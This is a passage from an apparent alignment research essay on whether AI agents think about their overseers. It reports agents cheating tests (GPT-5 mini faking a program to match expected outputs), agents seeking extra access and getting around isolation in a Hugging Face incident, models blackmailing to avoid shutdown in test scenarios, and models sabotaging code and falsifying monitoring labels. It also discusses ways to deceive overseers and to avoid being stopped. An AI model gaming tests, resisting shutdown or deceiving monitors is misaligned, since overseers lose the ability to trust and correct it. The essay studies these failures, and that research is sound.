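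In some runs, a prompt warned that the researchers would terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. This did not raise the average rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with only the threat and 2% with neither the threat nor a warning about cheating. But Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate and returned to tasks it had failed, writing in one case that it was at 69% and wanted to get above the limit. It was thinking about its survival, but it responded by doing its work. This isn't an unprompted question either, because the threat had raised the subject.

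These low rates also have weaknesses. Azarm and colleagues tuned their judges not to flag unnecessary use of administrator powers if it was common practice. They counted only actions, so their totals leave out agents that considered taking more access and decided against it. The argument predicts that such agents are more common than those that act. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, which may be too few for extra resources to be worth the effort of getting them.

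### Graders before resources

In *SysAdmin*, the judge also scored attempts to cheat a task's tests. Averaged over the seven models, cheating scored 3.6%, about four times the 0.87% for gathering unnecessary resources. Self-preservation scored 0.34%. In one case, GPT-5 mini couldn't build the program it was assigned, so it read the file of tests and made a fake that would give the expected outputs.

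We expect short-sighted agents to think more about graders than about resources, because one look at the tests can change what they do next, and training rewards good guesses about graders more often than it rewards thoughts about resources.

The task-free studies can't settle the matter. Szeider's agents had no scorer and almost nothing to acquire, so an ideal planner in their place would have had little reason to think about scoring or acquiring things. The agent on the island became interested in extra cubes only after it came across a way to make them.

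In the Hugging Face incident, the agents sought resources on a large scale. They tried to get freer access to the internet and other computers, built shared tools, and considered how much budget each of them had left. But they seem to have wanted these things mainly to help with the scorer. They found a use for resources only after direct work had failed and they had settled on a question about how they would be judged. This fits Bostrom's account, in which an agent wants money or access only as a means to other goals. An agent's interest in resources may therefore depend on its beliefs about its overseers, which in this case were wrong.

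Self-preservation was weaker still. Agents that needed to stay in operation to finish their exercises tried to delay or avoid experiments that might end their runs. One wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but other agents pressed it to keep a promise, and it appears to have gone ahead with the experiment. Many others had concluded that their scores were lost, so they no longer had a reason to stay in operation, and several gave it up.

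## Can an agent be kept from taking up certain questions?

The argument about unprompted questions assumes that an agent is free to think about anything. A designer who doesn't want an agent to study its overseers could try to make it unable to think about them, or could let it think about them but make sure it gains nothing from doing so.

### Fencing off part of the world

In a 2015 article for Arbital, an online wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky described closing a subject to an AI, which he called epistemic exclusion. An AI with such an exclusion would not model a chosen part of reality, or would model it only crudely, even where a better model would improve its predictions. If it could alter its own design, it would also have to want to keep the exclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such an AI.

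It is hard to keep an agent away from one question because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how you would make an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement, and that doesn't want to know what is there. Suppose it has to predict your electricity bill. It will do better if it keeps track of something in the house that uses more power in January. It may never call this thing a basement heater, but it now has a model of the heater. Yudkowsky expects many simple attempts to exclude a topic to fail this way.

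His other example is a brilliant mathematician that never learns whether 333 is a prime number. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. It would also have to avoid noticing that 333 isn't prime when asked to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. A designer would have to interfere with ordinary arithmetic to hide this one fact.

An overseer's preferences are at least as hard to hide. Suppose a designer bars the report-writing agent from thinking about its reviewer's taste but lets it keep records of which reports earned money. If the reviewer has rejected one long report, the chance that she prefers brevity rises from 30% to 77%. The agent can't draw that conclusion, but it can learn from its dealings with many reviewers that after a long report fails, a short one earns about 76 on average and another long one about 36. It then writes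 the same short report it would have written if it had thought about her taste.

Yudkowsky adds that an exclusion may only need to be good enough for its purpose. If the designer is worried that the agent will manipulate the reviewer, the rule "after a rejection, send a short one" is fairly harmless, because the agent can't use it to work out what would flatter or frighten the reviewer.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the idea to minds in general. A genie here is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie would understand materials and machines as well as it could but would model people only in simple, approved ways, much as B. F. Skinner's school of psychology avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. This would make it less able to manipulate its programmers and keep it from creating simulated people so detailed that they might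 be conscious.

The article considers two ways to build such an AI. One would recognize when a problem was turning into a problem about minds and switch to an approved model. It would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modeling a person, or anything that people partly affect, which covers most of what an AI would work on. The other would run on an algorithm its designers understood completely, would not improve itself, and would need a person's permission to model each new subject. The designers could then refuse permission for the subject of manipulating programmers. But an AI might ask for a new subject every second, and if each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at all times.

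The loss of usefulness would be severe in either case, because an AI that can't understand people can't help much with finding out what they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Arbital that he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

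This treatment suits language models poorly, because they learn by predicting what people wrote. Developers may do better with narrower exclusions. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for confining dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, to modules of a language model that developers can switch off. Confining the ability to guess what a grader wants would be harder, because a model probably uses much the same ability to work out what its user means.

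An AI that can redesign itself might also remove a block on thinking about a subject. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a proposal to stop an early superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences, because reasoning about them might give them influence over it. In the essay's scenario, the AI is loyal to its human makers but cleverer than they are, and it has to check for itself that they are who they seem to be. It notices that its thinking stops whenever it approaches the subject of distant superintelligences. Its makers may have put the block there to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence posing as them might have done so instead. The AI can't rule this out without thinking about the forbidden subject, so it removes the block out of loyalty to its makers.

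The essay therefore calls exclusions "metastable", meaning they hold until something disturbs them. It acknowledges that this is only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it. An AI with good reason to trust its makers could ask them about the block and accept their explanation. Still, the scenario shows that loyalty is not enough to protect an exclusion, since this AI removes it out of loyalty.

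### Would the agent find its way back?

Developers could train an AI to avoid certain thoughts about a subject, such as how to deceive its overseers, instead of hiding the subject from it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that this is much harder than it looks. Whether deception would serve an AI's objectives is a fact about the world, and training the AI not to think about it doesn't change that fact.

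To solve hard problems, an AI needs general skills for dealing with obstacles, such as investigating why something isn't working or restating the problem. If it can't pursue a line of thought that would help, its work will suffer, and it will tend to apply the same skills to that difficulty. It may then arrive at a plan that gets around its overseers without any step in its reasoning that looks like deception. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it to stop looking at problems from new angles would cripple it.

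This kind of training leaves the answer as valuable to the agent as before and blocks only the most direct way of reaching it. Soares infers that good behavior in an early, less capable AI is weak evidence that a later one will behave well, because the later one will have more ways of reaching the answer. An AI could also, without any deceptive thought, build another AI to do the work and fail to give it the same restrictions.

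Soares sees two ways to keep an AI from deceiving its operators. Developers could build an AI whose objectives deception really wouldn't serve. Such an AI could think as hard as it liked about whether to deceive them and still be harmless, because the correct answer would be no. Or developers could make sure that the AI never combines its skills in a way that leads it to see and exploit the advantage of deception. He thinks most people who expect honesty to be easy to train are relying on the second approach. He doesn't call it impossible, but he thinks developers would have to understand in detail which patterns of thought the AI has and how it is combining them. They would probably also need many skilled people to review new combinations as they arise.

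Soares illustrates the argument with an invented story, which he calls fanciful, and offers no experiment. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why an AI that couldn't think directly about deception would find such an elaborate workaround instead of a more mundane one. Soares thought the question was fair but didn't settle it. A later reviewer counted the essay among the most important influences on his view of alignment, but thought somebody should develop the argument with less reliance on stories.

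Several people who commented on the essay think the outcome is open. One suggested that an AI could be averse to getting around its own aversion as well as to deception itself. It would then also avoid looking for something that achieves the same result without technically counting as deception. He compared this to a firm whose staff believe in following certain rules. If someone proposes hiring contractors to do whatever a computer search recommends, so that no employee personally breaks a rule, a colleague will object that this is just a way around the rules. Such an AI might still find a workaround by accident, but it wouldn't look for one.

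The reply was that a powerful problem-solver searches widely for anything that works, so it will often come across deceptive plans. A filter strict enough to keep those plans out would also block much of its useful thinking, and a looser filter would miss disguised plans. To recognize every disguise, the filter would have to be as clever as the AI. On this view, the proposal works only if the AI itself cares about honesty and uses all its abilities to protect it, and nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a goal.

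Some commenters were more hopeful about that. They argued that if an AI cares about honesty roughly as much as finishing its task, it will put its intelligence into both, and may search its own plans for anything misleading and be pleased to find and fix it. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* similarly says that once an AI's goals include not deceiving people, it only needs to be capable enough to notice when it is doing so. But it also stresses that few possible AIs have such goals.

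The commenters disagreed most about whether developers could produce this goal by punishing deception. Punishment teaches an AI not to get caught as well as not to deceive. It may also make the subject unpleasant, so that the AI avoids checking whether its own plans are deceptive, just as people avoid looking for reasons they might be wrong. One participant thought this avoidance would almost never survive an AI's reflection on its own goals. Another pointed out that when people reflect on their love of ice cream, some embrace it and others fight it. He expected training by punishment to fail but would not rule out success, and he thought rewarding honest behavior might work better.

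### Making the questions worth less

In Soares's first solution, a designer can lower the value of thinking about a question by changing what the agent values, what it can do, or how many resources thinking takes. This doesn't require the agent to avoid any subject.

A narrower goal changes what the agent values. If a program scores each report for accuracy, the reviewer's taste no longer affects the score, so the agent gains nothing by thinking about it. An agent that cares only about the current session gains nothing by planning to have more computing time next week. But an agent with a narrow goal will also neglect things its user would want it to consider. An agent that cared only about tidy rows, for example, might have deleted the old customers from the client's spreadsheet. A narrow goal also doesn't remove every question about oversight, because an agent graded by a program still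 has reason to think about the program.

A smaller thinking budget raises the cost of each thought. This removes the least valuable thoughts first, even if they are part of the assigned work. If the cost of each activity in the report example rose from 3 to 6, the agent would stop polishing but would still think about the reviewer. It would stop thinking about her only if the cost rose above 21.

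Long lines of thought are easier to discourage than short ones. The delivery agent that had to check two conditions before applying for extra computing time would stop thinking about the subject if the penalty for each thought rose from 0.5 to more than about 1.7. A tight budget for thinking should therefore discourage complicated plans for getting resources sooner than it discourages guesses about what a grader wants.

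Budgets can also damage the thinking that developers want. *ExpThink* (2026) reports several ways of training a model to solve competition mathematics problems with less reasoning. When wrong answers carried no penalty, responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to fewer than 500 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell from about 55% to below 35%. With a better-balanced reward, responses shrank only to about 2,600 tokens and accuracy rose above 65%. Moderate cuts can evidently be made without lowering accuracy, but that is because they remove thoughts that weren't helping the score. A good guess about the grader does help the score, so these cuts are unlikely to remove it.

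The designer can also take away the options that depend on the answer. If the delivery firm stops taking applications for computing time, the agent gains nothing by wondering whether to apply, and the firm gives up the average gain of 3 from the simpler version of that example. The agent also has to believe the option is gone. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of getting the time some other way, on the same terms, and could settle the matter with one thought that costs 1. The thought is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2, so the agent skips it. On a job ten times as large, the thought still costs 1 but is worth 2, so the agent starts looking for the other way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation in a similar way.

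Finally, a designer could try to give the agent a goal under which it loses nothing when an overseer corrects or stops it. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 to the agent and there is a 10% chance that its overseer will stop it. Finding a way to prevent this is worth up to 10 if being stopped is worth 0, but nothing if being stopped is also worth 100.

The two figures don't have to match exactly, because thinking uses resources, which the agent counts as a loss. Suppose that with a thought that loses it 3, the agent could find a sure way to avoid being stopped, or to get itself stopped, with no further loss. It won't look for either as long as being stopped is worth between 70 and about 103. If the thought loses it only 0.1, the range narrows to between 99 and about 100.1. The designer therefore has less room for error with an agent that can think quickly and with few resources, and has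 to get the figure right for every job.

An agent that doesn't mind whether it is stopped also has no reason to tell its overseer that the stop button is broken. It would have a reason if it wanted her to be able to correct it. A commenter on Soares's essay noted that most desires don't include a desire to accept correction, so a designer would have to add it deliberately.

### Teaching a model why

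Developers can't write any of these goals directly into a language model, but they can train it towards stated principles. Since 2025 they have published much more evidence about how well that works. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training an AI agent not to protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing the person who is about to shut it down. In three fictional tests where this was possible, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in an average of 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned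 about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A less obvious data set worked better still. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. With 3 million tokens of these, the model did as well on the tests as with about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test can lower the measured rate of misbehavior without reducing it elsewhere, which makes the remaining misbehavior harder to detect.

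The researchers also print some of the model's reasoning after the training on advice. Faced with being wiped, the model lists blackmail as its first option and works out how it would do it. It rejects this as manipulative, considers whether it could preserve itself by technical means, and decides to comply. The researchers chose this example, and the emails in the test come close to prompting the question. But in this case the training clearly didn't stop the model from considering how to avoid being shut down. The training changed the model's answer, and that result is closer to Soares's first way out than to his second.

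Researchers disagree about whether such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison. The improvements from training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself aimed at making the model harmless.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. They then trained both, along with a third copy that had been given neither set, on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior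 did best. On realistic tests of agents, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. In conversation, both copies trained on documents did as well as the third or better, and on one test the copy trained on bad behavior did best.

The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may just make the subject more prominent to the model. They also warn that training like this might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved. The training would then encourage questions about overseers, which some designers would want to prevent.

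Other recent methods teach a model to apply principles it has not met in training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles it is given. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons across five models, judges preferred the results of this training to those from simply stating the principles in the prompt. A developer could give such a model a principle against investigating its graders, but these comparisons measure how well the answers follow the principles, not which questions the model considers before answering.

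In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put such principles into a small add-on that developers can turn up or down while the model is in use. Turning it up makes the model harder to trick into harmful behavior, but also less willing to carry out harmless requests.

Training a model directly against the thoughts it writes down is riskier, because the model may learn to hide those thoughts rather than stop having them, as o3 may have done with its guesses about graders.

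Models from several developers still act badly on their own initiative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models working as agents sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say developers also need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. A model trained on such rewards might still wonder what its grader rewards, but a correct guess would lead it to act as the constitution already requires.
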